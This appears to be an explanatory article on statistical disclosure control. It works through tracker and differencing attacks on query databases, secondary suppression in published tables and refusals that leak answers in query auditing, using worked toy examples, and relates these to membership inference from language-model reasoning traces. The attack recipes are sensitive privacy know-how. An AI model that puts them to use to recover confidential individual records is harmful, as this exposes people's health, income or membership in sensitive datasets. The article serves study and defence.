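# Tracker and Differencing Attacks on Statistical Databases as a Precedent for Membership Leaks from AI Reasoning Traces

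## Statistical releases, reasoning traces and the question of membership

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish figures about a population without revealing facts about individual people or firms. Its practitioners found that a release that looks harmless by itself can expose someone when combined with other releases. Many large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write out intermediate working before they answer, and some providers show that working to users. Developers now face the related question of whether releasing more of this working can let an outsider learn which individual records went into the system.

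### What agencies release, and what can leak

A statistical office collects answers from people and firms under a duty of confidentiality, and must publish useful statistics from them. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025), a manual for European statistical offices, sorts this output into four kinds. Tables are the oldest. A frequency table counts the people in each cell, such as the unemployed residents of a region, while a magnitude table adds up a quantity, such as the turnover of all firms in one industry. A query database lets users choose which counts, sums or averages to request, and the records a query summarises are its query set. Microdata are the individual records, one row per respondent, without names or identity numbers. Some offices also let researchers analyse detailed records inside a secure facility, and check the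 results before release.

Agencies protect these outputs in two broad ways. Suppression withholds a statistic, or refuses a query, that the agency judges too revealing. Perturbation slightly changes the data or the released figures by adding noise, rounding or swapping values. Protection is difficult because both methods make the outputs less useful. As Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer (2018) point out in *The future of statistical disclosure control*, an agency that cared nothing for usefulness could eliminate the risk by withholding everything. Withholding only the risky items doesn't always work, because an attacker can sometimes build a tracker, a query condition that lets them compute a refused statistic from permitted ones.

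When protection fails, a data release can reveal which record belongs to a person or a confidential fact about them. Suppose a clinic publishes patient records without names, and Alice knows the age, job and postcode of her neighbour Neil. (Alice and Neil come from Domingo-Ferrer (2025), *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*; the clinic is an addition.) If only one row fits Neil, Alice has found his record, which is called identity disclosure, or re-identification. If five rows fit and all five list diabetes, she has learned Neil's diagnosis without knowing which row is his, which is called attribute disclosure. Identity disclosure can also occur without attribute disclosure, since re-identifying a row that holds nothing confidential tells Alice nothing new.

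Now suppose the clinic treats only addiction. If Alice learns that Neil is in the file, she learns that he was treated for addiction, even if she can't find his row or read any column. This is called membership disclosure, and it is the harm that matters most for what follows.

Agencies worked on the other two for decades before membership got much attention, partly because everyone is in a national census, so membership in it is no secret. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) adds that membership rose to prominence with machine learning because it is often the only plausible target for an outsider who can see only a model's outputs. The idea came from statistics, though. Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, trace it to work by Homer and colleagues on published genomic statistics, which Shokri and colleagues later applied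 to machine-learning classifiers.

*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) describes the problem in terms general enough to cover both statistical releases and language models. An organisation holds a database x and releases M(x), the output of some procedure M. M(x) could be a table, a trained model or text that a trained model writes. An adversary uses M(x) to decide whether a particular target is in x. To be safe, the analysis assumes the worst case, in which the adversary already has every other record in the database and knows the target's attributes, so that only the target's presence is unknown. An outsider probing a language model is usually in a much weaker position, because they have the passage in question but know little about the rest of the training data.

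Health-data custodians run secure facilities known as trusted research environments, and researchers now want to take trained models out of them as well as tables. According to *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, checking such models for disclosure is still a specialist activity.

### How text goes into a model and a reasoning trace comes out

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers set these weights in stages. They first collect text from across the internet, clean it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true continuation a little more probable. Pre-training covers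 billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. Developers may fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more specialised collection, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

A training document remains in the finished model only as a small effect on its weights. One common family of membership tests relies on this effect. As Wu and Cao explain, models tend to predict text from their training data more confidently than other text. These tests produce false alarms because a good model also predicts plenty of unseen text confidently.

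A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answers that it is a sugar cube and gives a strained justification. The reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on a coffee bean. OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, which may be many times the length of the answer.

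Who can read a reasoning trace depends on the provider. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, can run it privately and read the whole trace. Most people use models through a company's own service, where access varies. DeepSeek's guide for programmers, *Thinking Mode*, describes a service that returns the chain of thought in a field next to the answer. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning and offers a trace summary, a shortened rewriting, in its place. Google also offers summaries of its Gemini models' raw thoughts. Anthropic's guide for Claude, *Thinking*, says that a different model writes the summary and that no setting returns the original. Anthropic's newest models return the summary only if the programmer asks for it.

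These arrangements resemble the choice between microdata and tables, since a summary draws on the same material as the trace but has less detail. The resemblance is loose because an agency can write down the exact rule that turns its records into a table and study what the rule discloses, while a model that condenses another model's reasoning follows no such rule.

### Why anyone would want to know

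Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record or text was in a dataset or in a model's training data. Items that were included are called members, and the rest are non-members.

Medical records show the privacy risk most clearly. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) notes that if a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of people with HIV or cancer, confirming that someone's record was in the set reveals that person's illness. Membership tests can also extract an attribute. Domingo-Ferrer describes an attacker who tests several versions of the same record, each with a different disease, such as AIDS or cancer, and sees which version the test identifies as a member.

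Membership tests also have uses unrelated to illness. A novelist may want to know whether a developer trained on a copyrighted book. A researcher may suspect that questions from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, leaked into the training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory more than skill. Because the novelist runs the same test as the snooper, a provider that makes membership harder to detect protects the patient but also makes its own conduct harder to check.

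Researchers disagree about how much harm a successful membership test does. Domingo-Ferrer argues that if the training data cover only part of a population, Alice cannot be sure that a matching record is Neil's, because it may belong to someone else with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny being in the data. If the data cover the whole population, Alice learns nothing new by confirming that Neil is included. Jebreel and colleagues turn this reasoning into a list of conditions that an attack must meet to count as a real threat, and they judge the threat weak for predictive models, such as classifiers that assign a label to each input.

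The dilemma is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, complete coverage does not make membership common knowledge. A training set can cover every patient of one clinic without Alice knowing whether Neil was ever a patient there. Second, the argument from look-alikes suits short records with a few columns. Two patients may well share an age and a postcode, but they are very unlikely to share a 300-word discharge letter. Long text can still be ambiguous, because a page of a novel may have reached the training data through a review or a fan site. In that case, a positive result on the page does not show that the developer ever had the book.

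### Scoring a membership test

A membership test gives each passage a score, and a higher score means that the passage looks more like a member of the model's training data. The test's AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that it scores a random member above a random non-member, with a tie counting as half. For example, 100 members and 100 non-members form 10,000 pairs. If the member has the higher score in 7,000 of those pairs, with no ties, the AUC is 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

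AUC covers the whole range of scores, but someone who wants to make an accusation cares about the highest ones. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. If exactly 5 of the 100 non-members and 20 of the 100 members score above the threshold, the true-positive rate is 20% at a 5% false-positive rate. Guessing would catch about 5 members at that rate. A second test with the same AUC of 0.70 might catch only 8 because it distinguishes members from non-members well among passages with middling scores but badly among those with extreme scores.

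In this sample, 20 of the 25 flagged passages really are members, so a flag is right 80% of the time. That figure depends on the even split between members and non-members, which an outsider rarely enjoys. Jebreel and colleagues use a formula for precision, the share of flagged items that are members, which takes the split into account:

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Here p is the share of members among the candidates, TPR is the true-positive rate, and FPR is the false-positive rate. If 100 of 1,000 candidate passages are members, the same test flags 20 of them along with 45 of the 900 non-members, and precision falls to 31%. If only 10 in 1,000 are members, precision falls to about 4%.

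Jebreel and colleagues ask for at least 95% precision with p, the prior probability of membership, at 10%. In a pool of 1,000 candidates, a test that catches a fifth of the members could then raise only about one false alarm among the 900 non-members, a rate near 0.1%. An experiment with 100 non-members cannot measure a rate that low, because one false alarm is already 1%. This strict standard suits a snooper who checks many names. A novelist with independent grounds for suspicion starts from a much higher p, so the same score supports a more confident conclusion.

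### Training data and prompt data

A trace can also leak information from the prompt, which includes the user's question, any attached documents, and any instructions a company has added. Reasoning models often begin by going over this material, and Anthropic lists restating the question among the things Claude does while it works. If a doctor pastes a patient's letter into a hospital assistant, the trace may repeat the diagnosis, and anyone who can read the trace can learn it without inference or statistics. This kind of leak doesn't depend on what data the model was trained on.

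Membership inference concerns what a model's weights retain from training. The tester normally has to put the candidate passage into the prompt, so words from the passage that appear in the trace are not evidence that the model was trained on it. Any evidence has to come from how the model carries out its task with the passage, and *When Reasoning Leaks Membership* (2026) reports that traces do carry such a signal.

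If a provider trains later models on its users' conversations, the letter that the doctor pasted in as a prompt becomes a training record. A membership test on the next model could then, in principle, detect it.

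## The tracker: computing a refused answer from permitted ones

A query database can expose a person when someone asks about a group of one, so the simplest protection is to refuse a question when too few people match it. Such size limits are still common. *QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) lists them among the defences of present-day query systems, some of which return a dummy value such as 0 instead of refusing.

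Researchers have known since the 1970s that a size limit alone gives little protection. In *Identification and Retrieval of Personal Records from a Statistical Data Bank* (1975), Jan Schlörer described a way around the limit that uses only permitted counts. In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz extended the method to totals and found a version that uses one well-chosen group to compute any answer the database refuses.

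### Why the rule needs two limits

*The Tracker* works through its attacks on an invented college with 12 employees. Salaries are in thousands of dollars and political contributions in dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary ($K) | Contribution ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
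| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
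| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

Users never see this table. They type a description, such as "female and mathematics", and get either the number of people who match or the total of their salaries or contributions.

Suppose an outsider knows that Dodd is a female computer science professor and wants to learn her salary. If the database has no protection, two counts are enough. The first shows that there is only one female computer science professor, and the second shows that one female computer science professor earns $15K, so Dodd earns $15K. If the second count had been 0, the outsider would have learned that Dodd does not earn $15K, which Denning and colleagues call a negative compromise.

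To stop this, the college sets a minimum group size, k. With k = 2, the system refuses both counts. But the outsider can still ask about everyone except Dodd. The salaries of all 12 employees add up to $194K, and the salaries of the 11 who are not female computer science professors add up to $179K. The difference, $15K, is Dodd's salary. The group of 11 meets the minimum size, so the system answers the query, and anyone who has the grand total can subtract the large group's total from it to get the small group's.

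The college therefore has to refuse very large groups as well. If n is the number of records and C is a description, the full rule, known as query-set-size control, is to answer only when

k ≤ COUNT(C) ≤ n − k

where COUNT(C) is the number of people who match C. With n = 12 and k = 2, the system answers questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. The rule also blocks the question about all 12, although this achieves nothing, because a user can add the men's total to the women's.

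A minimum group size of k = 2 is low. Dodd and Irons are the only women in computer science, and the system will disclose their total salary of $18K. Irons knows that she earns $3K, so she can work out that Dodd earns $15K. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlörer, 1983) gives this as a reason to treat groups of two as sensitive too. A higher k prevents this subtraction. The attacks below work at k = 2, and most of them still work at a much higher k.

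### The individual tracker

The outsider splits the description of Dodd into its two parts, "female" and "computer science professor", and first asks for the total salary of all women. There are five, so the system gives the total, $90K. The outsider then asks for the total salary of women who are not computer science professors. There are four, so the system gives that total too, $75K. Subtracting gives $15K, the figure the system had refused to release.

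The general recipe starts with a description C that fits only the target and splits it into two parts, A and B, so that C means "A and B". The description T, "A and not B", is the individual tracker. Everyone who matches A matches either C or T, and nobody matches both, so

q(C) = q(A) − q(T)

where q can be a count or a total. The attack goes through whenever the groups for A and T both fall within the permitted range. The outsider can also use it to check that C really does pick out one person. There are five women, and four of them are not computer science professors, so exactly one is.

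Schlörer's original version was slower because it used only counts, so the outsider had to guess the salary. Suppose the guess is $25K. The outsider asks how many women are either not computer science professors or earn $25K. The answer is 4, the same as the count for the tracker alone, so Dodd does not earn $25K. With a guess of $15K, the count rises to 5. Only Dodd could have been added, so she earns $15K. Asking for salary totals makes the guessing unnecessary, an improvement Denning and colleagues credit to a researcher named Palme.

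If the groups for A and T are too small, an attacker can pad both with the same unrelated people, a group Schlörer called a mask. Suppose the college raises k to 5, so that the system only answers questions about groups of five, six or seven. It now refuses the query about the four women who are not computer science professors. The outsider adds the two male administrators, who earn $30K between them, to both groups. The women and the male administrators are seven people with a total of $120K. Without Dodd, they are six people with a total of $105K. The difference is still $15K. Padding fails only at k = 6, because every permitted group then has exactly six members and no two can differ by Dodd alone.

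Padding can also come from fake records in systems that accept new data from the public. *The Tracker* assumes that nobody adds or deletes records during an attack, but *Private Vulnerability Testing for User Oversharing* (2026) considers attackers who insert junk until a small group passes the size threshold. Random junk rarely works because a random record is very unlikely to match a description with many attributes. An attacker who already knows which groups the target belongs to can succeed by sending many duplicates.

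### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker works for one target, and the outsider has to build a new one for the next. The main contribution of Denning and colleagues was the general tracker, a single description that works for every refused query. It can be any description T whose group is neither too small nor too large:

2k ≤ COUNT(T) ≤ n − 2k

In the college, with k = 2, that means a group of four to eight people. There are seven men, so "male" is a general tracker.

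The method splits the refused group C into the people who match T and the people who don't, and computes each part by padding and subtracting. Padding C with everyone in T and then subtracting T leaves the part of C that lies outside T. Padding C with everyone outside T and then subtracting them leaves the part that lies inside. Adding the two parts gives

q(C) = [q(C or T) − q(T)] + [q(C or not T) − q(not T)]

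The two subtracted terms, q(T) and q(not T), together cover everybody exactly once, so their sum is the total for the whole database. Denning and colleagues call it Q and write the formula as

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q

The men and Dodd together earn $119K. The query "Dodd or not male" matches the five women, since Dodd is one of them, and they earn $90K. Q is the men's $104K plus the women's $90K, or $194K. The formula gives $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K for Dodd, the same answer as before.

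Because the outsider knows that Dodd is a woman, they can take a shortcut and subtract the total for the men ($104K) from the total for the men plus Dodd ($119K), which leaves $15K. Denning and Schlörer use the same shortcut in a later example, where they pad a refused cell with seven unrelated people, get a count of 8, and subtract 7 to get 1. The longer formula is for cases where the attacker doesn't know whether the target matches T, or where only some of the people in C match it.

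The limits on T ensure that the system will answer every question the formula uses. The group "C or T" has at least 2k members, because T alone has that many. If C is a small group that the system refuses, it has fewer than k members. T has at most n − 2k, so "C or T" has fewer than n − k and stays within the permitted range. The same argument has to work for "not T", so "not T" must also have at most n − 2k members. T therefore needs at least 2k members, although k would be enough for the system to answer a question about T itself.

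If the system refused C because it was too large, the attacker applies the same method to the people outside C and subtracts the result from Q. For example, the system refuses to give the total contributions of everyone who is male or a professor, because that group includes 11 of the 12 employees, all but Irons. The men plus Irons gave $695, the women gave $510, and all 12 employees gave $1,195. Irons therefore gave $695 + $510 − $1,195 = $10, and the refused total is $1,195 − $10 = $1,185.

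The attacker needs two queries to find Q. After that, computing each refused statistic takes two more, or four if the attacker doesn't know whether the group is too small or too large and tries the wrong formula first.

No general tracker can exist once k is more than a quarter of n, because 2k is then greater than n − 2k. The college has then ruled out more than half of all possible group sizes, but its data still isn't safe. Denning and colleagues also describe a double tracker, a pair of descriptions T and U where everyone in T is also in U. T must have between k and n − 2k members, and U between 2k and n − k. The attacker finds the total for the part of C outside T as before. To get the total for the part inside T, the attacker takes the total for U and subtracts the total for U without that part.

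This works for k up to a third of n. With k = 4, the college answers only questions about groups of four to eight people, and "mathematics" (T, four people) and "professor" (eight people) form a double tracker. Mathematicians gave $900 in political contributions, and mathematicians plus Dodd gave $950, so the part of Dodd's total outside T is $50. Because Dodd isn't a mathematician, the professors' total is $1,150 with or without the people who are in both C and mathematics, so the part inside T is zero and Dodd gave $50 in all.

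Denning and colleagues didn't look for a universal method for values of k between a third and a half of n, because they thought it would be too complex to be worthwhile. According to Schlörer, individual trackers usually exist even in that range, as the attack with the two male administrators illustrates. A database that refuses so many queries is also of little use to honest researchers.

### Varied databases always have a tracker

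Denning and colleagues proved a simple sufficient condition for a general tracker to exist. The people in the database are divided into classes that don't overlap and that users can describe separately, such as people who share a particular salary. If there are at least 2k + 1 of these classes and n is at least 4k, some combination of them is a general tracker.

To see why, we take a sample of exactly 4k records that includes at least one from every class. (If there are more than 2k + 1 classes, we merge some until 2k + 1 remain.) Suppose some of these classes together hold exactly 2k of the sampled records, and let T describe everyone in those classes. T then matches at least 2k people. The only other people it could match are the n − 4k outside the sample, so it matches at most 2k + (n − 4k) = n − 2k. T therefore meets both limits for a general tracker.

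We still have to show that some set of classes together holds exactly 2k of the sampled records. The paper proves this by induction, but a shorter argument also works. If every class had two records in the sample, there would be 4k + 2 records, two more than the sample contains. If we call any records above two in a class its surplus, the number of single-record classes must exceed the total surplus by exactly two. A class of size m has a surplus of m − 2, so there are at least m single-record classes. We can build the set by adding the classes with more than one record one at a time, skipping any that would push the total above 2k. If a class of size m doesn't fit, fewer than m places are left, and there are enough single-record classes to fill them. If all of these classes fit, the single-record classes make up the rest.

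With k = 2, for example, the sample has eight records in five classes, perhaps of sizes 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Taking the class of three, skipping the class of two and adding one single-record class gives the required total of four.

A database with fewer classes may or may not have a general tracker. When k = 2, a general tracker for a database of eight people must match exactly four of them. Classes of 1, 1, 1 and 5 people can't be combined to make four, so that database has no general tracker, but if there are two classes of four, either class is one. The college database needs only five classes to guarantee a general tracker, and its salary column has seven different values. One of its trackers is "Earns $15K or less", which describes five people.

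Real databases usually have far more variety than this. Schlörer took 100 random records from a medical database of more than 30,000 and found that 98 of them could be singled out by ten or fewer characteristics. Denning and colleagues note the irony that the variety that makes records identifiable also makes a database valuable for research.

### Finding a tracker

A tracker is useful only if the attacker can find it in a reasonable time. To find an individual tracker, the attacker tries different ways of splitting the description of the target. An attacker who knows ten characteristics of a patient has 2¹⁰ subsets to try, so the search takes at most about 1,024 queries, which a program can run easily.

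General trackers are even easier to find, because most groups are of middling size. If 12 people could all be told apart, there would be 4,095 possible non-empty groups, and 3,498 of them, about 85%, would have four to eight members. With k fixed, this share rises as the database grows. Denning and colleagues cite a result by Schlörer that often more than 99% of possible groups are trackers, so an attacker is likely to find one by guessing.

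That figure is based on the assumption that every value of a characteristic is equally common, which is rarely true. "Has a rare blood disorder" picks out too small a group to work as a tracker, but a user can choose a common characteristic instead. "Male" or "older than 40" will work in most databases of people. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had thoroughly studied real databases, though nothing since has made the attack look harder. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer, writing for the UK's statistical service in 2018, still say that trackers are feasible and require little effort for any subgroup of records.

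Denning and colleagues conclude that a database can't both give exact statistics about arbitrary groups and keep individual facts completely secret. They find changes to the data or the answers, such as random noise, more promising than limits on the form of queries.

Size limits are still used alongside other protections. *DPSQL+* (2026) describes software that refuses to answer queries about any group of fewer than k people and also adds noise to its answers. The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output. The software checks the exact count as well as the noisy one, because the noisy count can be above the threshold when the true count is below it.

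### What the attack needs

The tracker requires overlapping query sets, additive statistics, exact answers, and outside knowledge of the target. Any other kind of release is vulnerable to the same attack only to the extent that it meets these conditions, and each condition suggests a defence.

All the subtractions above compare two groups that share most of their members. The operator could therefore refuse a query that overlaps too much with an earlier one. Denning and Schlörer reject this idea because it would make the database useless for research. A user who had seen the total salary of all employees could no longer ask for the total for men. Small overlaps can also be enough if users may list the people in a group by name. Take seven people and five groups of three:

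- persons 1, 2 and 3
- persons 4, 5 and 6
- persons 1, 4 and 7
- persons 2, 5 and 7
- persons 3, 6 and 7

No two groups have more than one person in common. But if an attacker adds the totals for the last three groups and subtracts the totals for the first two, every salary cancels out except person 7's, which is counted three times. Dividing by three gives that salary.

A more selective defence is to keep a record of all past answers and refuse a query only when the new answer would complete such a calculation. Denning and Schlörer describe an algorithm by Chin and Özsoyoğlu that does this for totals. Its running time grows with the square of the number of records, so it suits small databases. It also detects only exact disclosures about one person, so it would miss an attacker who could narrow Dodd's salary to between $14K and $16K. Elliot and Domingo-Ferrer add that users can collude.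 If the operator checks each user's history separately, one person can ask for the women's total and a friend can ask for the same total without Dodd.

Another option is to divide the database into fixed blocks of people and answer only questions about whole blocks. Subtracting one answer from another can then isolate a block but never a person within it. However, the operator must refuse many harmless questions because they include some members of a block but not others.

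The attack also requires that the figure for a combined group be the sum of the figures for its parts. This is true of counts and totals, and of sums of squares and higher powers, which *The Tracker* also covers. It isn't true of averages, but anyone who knows the number of people in a group can multiply its average by that number to get the total. Medians can't be converted this way, but they can still reveal a person's salary. Suppose all salaries are different and each group's median is the salary of one of its members. If two groups have only one person in common and the same median, that median is the shared person's salary.

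Limiting how users phrase their questions doesn't remove additivity. Schlörer's technique required "and" together with either "not" or "or". Denning and Schlörer point out that even when a system accepts only "and", users can build most other groups by adding and subtracting the ones that "and" describes. In their example, an electrical engineering department has one female professor. Her salary is the total salary of the department's professors minus the total salary of its male professors. Neither question needs "not", because the column for sex has only two values, so "male" already means "not female".

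Exact answers matter because the attacker is looking for a small difference between large numbers. Suppose the college rounds all totals to the nearest $10K. The women's total stays at $90K, and the total without Dodd becomes $80K. Each true total could be up to $5K higher or lower, so the outsider learns only that Dodd earns between $0 and $20K. But the outsider can repeat the attack with the men as padding. The men's total becomes $100K and the total for the men plus Dodd becomes $120K, which puts her salary between $10K and $30K. Together, the two attacks narrow it to between $10K and $20K. Inexact answers make each subtraction less informative, but an attacker who can ask enough different questions can recover some of the lost precision.

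An attacker needs outside knowledge to connect a number to a name. Denning and colleagues stress that a general tracker requires no prior knowledge of anyone in the database, which is true of the calculation. A stranger can use one to find that there is only one female computer science professor and that she earns $15K. But to connect that salary to Dodd, the stranger also has to know that Dodd works at the college and fits that description. The operator can't control what outsiders know, and a colleague, relative or employer may easily know ten things about a patient.

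With enough of this knowledge, an attacker can use a tracker to learn membership as well as salaries. Suppose the addiction clinic that may have treated Neil lets people query its patient database, subject to a size limit, and Alice knows that nobody else in the area shares his age, job and postcode. The system rejects her query for the number of patients matching that description, so she computes the count with a tracker. If it is 1, Neil was a patient, and if it is 0, he wasn't.

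## Suppressed table cells and refusals that reveal the answer

Readers can't run a tracker on a printed table, because the statistical office chose the groups in advance. The office also blanks the counts it considers risky, but most tables include totals, so readers can subtract a row's visible cells from its total to get the sum of the hidden ones.

Statistical offices still rely on the old method of blanking table cells. The US Census Bureau applied differential privacy to its 2020 census tables, but according to the UK Statistics Authority's *EAP215 Statistical Disclosure Control and Differential Privacy* (2024), the bureau still protects most of its other outputs by suppressing counts below a threshold and redesigning tables.

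### Why small counts are risky

According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), a guide for officials who publish statistics, counts of 1 and 2 are usually risky. A count of 1 isolates one person, and with a count of 2, either person may be able to identify the other. In separate guidance on administrative records, the Government Analysis Function gives an example about women who claim benefits in a small area:

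| Age | Sickness benefit | Child benefit | Housing benefit | All claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25 to 49 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 to 59 | 7 | 18 | 5 | 30 |
| Over 59 | 1 | 19 | 2 | 22 |
| All ages | 9 | 37 | 19 | 65 |

Only one claimant is aged 16 to 24, so anyone who knows that she claims one of these benefits can see that it is sickness benefit. A larger count can reveal just as much if the rest of its row is zero. All 12 claimants aged 25 to 49 receive housing benefit, so a neighbour who knows that one of them claims a benefit can tell that it is housing benefit. Offices therefore sometimes have to hide zeros too.

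The guidance recommends merging categories first. If the office combines everyone under 60, the youngest claimant becomes one of 8 women on sickness benefit. But the row for women over 59 still contains a 1 and a 2, so the office has to merge further or blank cells.

### One blank is not enough

A smaller table shows what blanking involves. Suppose an office hides every count from 1 to 4, and only one cell in this table falls in that range:

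| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row A | 3 | 12 | 15 | 30 |
| Row B | 9 | 8 | 13 | 30 |
| Total | 12 | 20 | 28 | 60 |

If the office blanks only the 3, a reader can recover it from the row, since 30 − 12 − 15 = 3. If the office also blanks the 12, the reader can still recover the 3 from the first column, since 12 − 9 = 3. If it then blanks the 9, the reader can recover the 12 from the second column, since 20 − 8 = 12, and use it in row A to find the 3. The office therefore has to blank the 8 too.

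Statisticians call blanking the risky cell primary suppression. Blanking the other three is secondary suppression, which hides safe cells so that nobody can calculate the risky one. With all four cells blank, let x be the count in the first cell. Given the totals, the other cell in row A must be 15 − x, and the two in row B must be 12 − x and 5 + x. No count can be negative, so x could be any whole number from 0 to 12.

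The office could have used the third column instead of the second. That would also leave x anywhere from 0 to 12, but the four blanks would hide 40 people instead of 32. Statistics Netherlands' *Statistical Disclosure Control* describes the aim as making the risky cells ambiguous enough while suppressing as little information as possible. This is difficult in large tables with many subtotals, and offices use specialist software for it.

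An office could also leave out totals, but that loses information too. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the European handbook, points out that if an office hides one subsector of an industry and the industry's total, users can no longer work out the total. In the small table, removing row A's total wouldn't be enough, because subtracting row B's total from the grand total gives it back. The office would also have to remove the grand total and the first column's total.

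The benefits table shows how much information secondary suppression can remove. The guidance treats the table's zeros and ones as unsafe, which applies to six cells containing two women in all. Protecting those cells means also blanking three others, which contain another 33 women. That leaves nine of the 12 inner cells blank, with only the row for ages 50 to 59 and the totals still visible. The guidance calls the result safe but says that little useful information remains.

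### What the blanks give away

The range of 0 to 12 applies only if the reader doesn't know why the office hid the cells. If the office announces that it hides counts from 1 to 4 and publishes zeros, the reader knows that at least one of the four hidden cells must contain a count from 1 to 4. If x were 5, for example, the cells would be 5, 10, 7 and 10, and the office would have had no reason to hide any of them. The same reasoning rules out 0, 6 and 7, so nine of the 13 possible values remain. The UK Health Security Agency's *data management in official statistics policy* allows staff to reveal more on purpose by replacing a small count with a range such as "1 to 4", which would leave only four values.

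In business statistics, a decision to publish can itself reveal information. Under one common rule, an office publishes an industry's total turnover only if the firms outside the top two add up to at least some percentage, p, of the largest firm's turnover. The rule is meant to stop the second-largest firm from subtracting its own figure from the total to get a close estimate of the largest firm's. Suppose the published total is £150 million and the second-largest firm turned over £40 million. That firm can work out that the others turned over £110 million between them, so the largest turned over less than £110 million. If it also knows that p is 10%, it can lower that limit to £100 million, because the smaller firms must add at least a tenth of the largest firm's figure. The Government Analysis Function tells offices to keep the values in this rule confidential.

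### Subtracting one table from another

Secondary suppression stops readers from recovering a suppressed cell within one table. The guidance warns that it does not protect against differencing, in which someone subtracts a figure in one table from a figure in another. For instance, if one table groups children as 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and another as 0 to 5 and 6 to 10, subtracting the 0 to 4 count from the 0 to 5 count gives the number of five-year-olds. That number may be small even if all four published counts are large.

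Geographical boundaries cause the same problem. The UK publishes figures for wards, which are electoral districts, and for Super Output Areas, which are statistical areas with different boundaries. If a statistical area consisted of one ward and one extra street, and the area had 58 claimants and the ward had 57, subtraction would show that one claimant lives on that street. Suppressing small counts would not prevent this, because neither published count is small.

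Successive releases can also expose people, and the guidance warns particularly about daily figures, which change little from one day to the next. However, subtracting one day's count from another's is less certain than subtracting one area's count from another's. If a count rises from 57 to 58, one person may have joined, or three may have joined and two left. The attacker needs some other reason to think that one person joined and nobody left.

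Publishing two protected versions of the same table can also reveal hidden counts. The guidance presents the merged benefits table and the blanked one as alternatives, and an office that published both would reveal most of what it had hidden. The merged table shows the three hidden counts for women over 59. It also shows that 8 women under 60 claim sickness benefit, and the blanked table shows that 7 of these are aged 50 to 59, so the other is aged 16 to 49. The same subtraction gives 0 for child benefit and 12 for housing benefit. Five of the nine blanks are now known exactly, and only two possibilities remain for the other four. Either the youngest claimant receives sickness benefit, or she receives housing benefit and one of the women aged 25 to 49 receives sickness benefit.

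Some combinations of releases are risky even without subtraction. In another example from the guidance, two releases both cover education and number of children. The first also covers sex, ethnic group, age and country of birth, and the second also covers occupation, religion and sexual orientation. If someone has an unusual combination of education and number of children, a reader may be able to connect that person's age and ethnic group in the first release with their religion and sexual orientation in the second.

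According to guidance from the Government Analysis Function, an office that always uses the same areas and categories avoids differencing, but different users need different breakdowns. The guidance therefore recommends logging releases and checking each new table against the log. This is harder when users build their own tables online, as they can with data from the 2021 census of England and Wales.

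### When a refusal is the answer

Computer scientists call the automated version of this check query auditing. An auditing program refuses any question whose answer, combined with earlier answers, would expose somebody. Chin and Özsoyoğlu's algorithm does this for totals. With some other statistics, the refusal itself can expose the person.

Let a, b and c be three people's salaries. A user asks for the highest of the three, max(a, b, c), and the system answers 9. The user then asks for max(a, b). If a or b is 9, the answer is 9 again, and c could be anything up to 9. If both are lower, the answer is below 9, and c must be 9. An auditor that refuses only when the true answer would expose someone will refuse only in the second case, so the refusal shows that c = 9.

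The user can repeat this with the other pairs. If one of the three earns more than the others, the system answers 9 until the user asks about the pair that excludes the top earner, and then it refuses. By going through the whole database three people at a time, the user can learn one exact salary from each trio that has a single top earner, or up to a third of all the salaries.

One refusal can also expose several people at once. In *Query Auditing*, Shmatikov teaches students an example devised by Kobbi Nissim. The system reports that three numbers add up to 15, then refuses to give the largest. Giving the largest would expose someone only if it were 5, because all three numbers would then have to be 5, so the refusal reveals all three.

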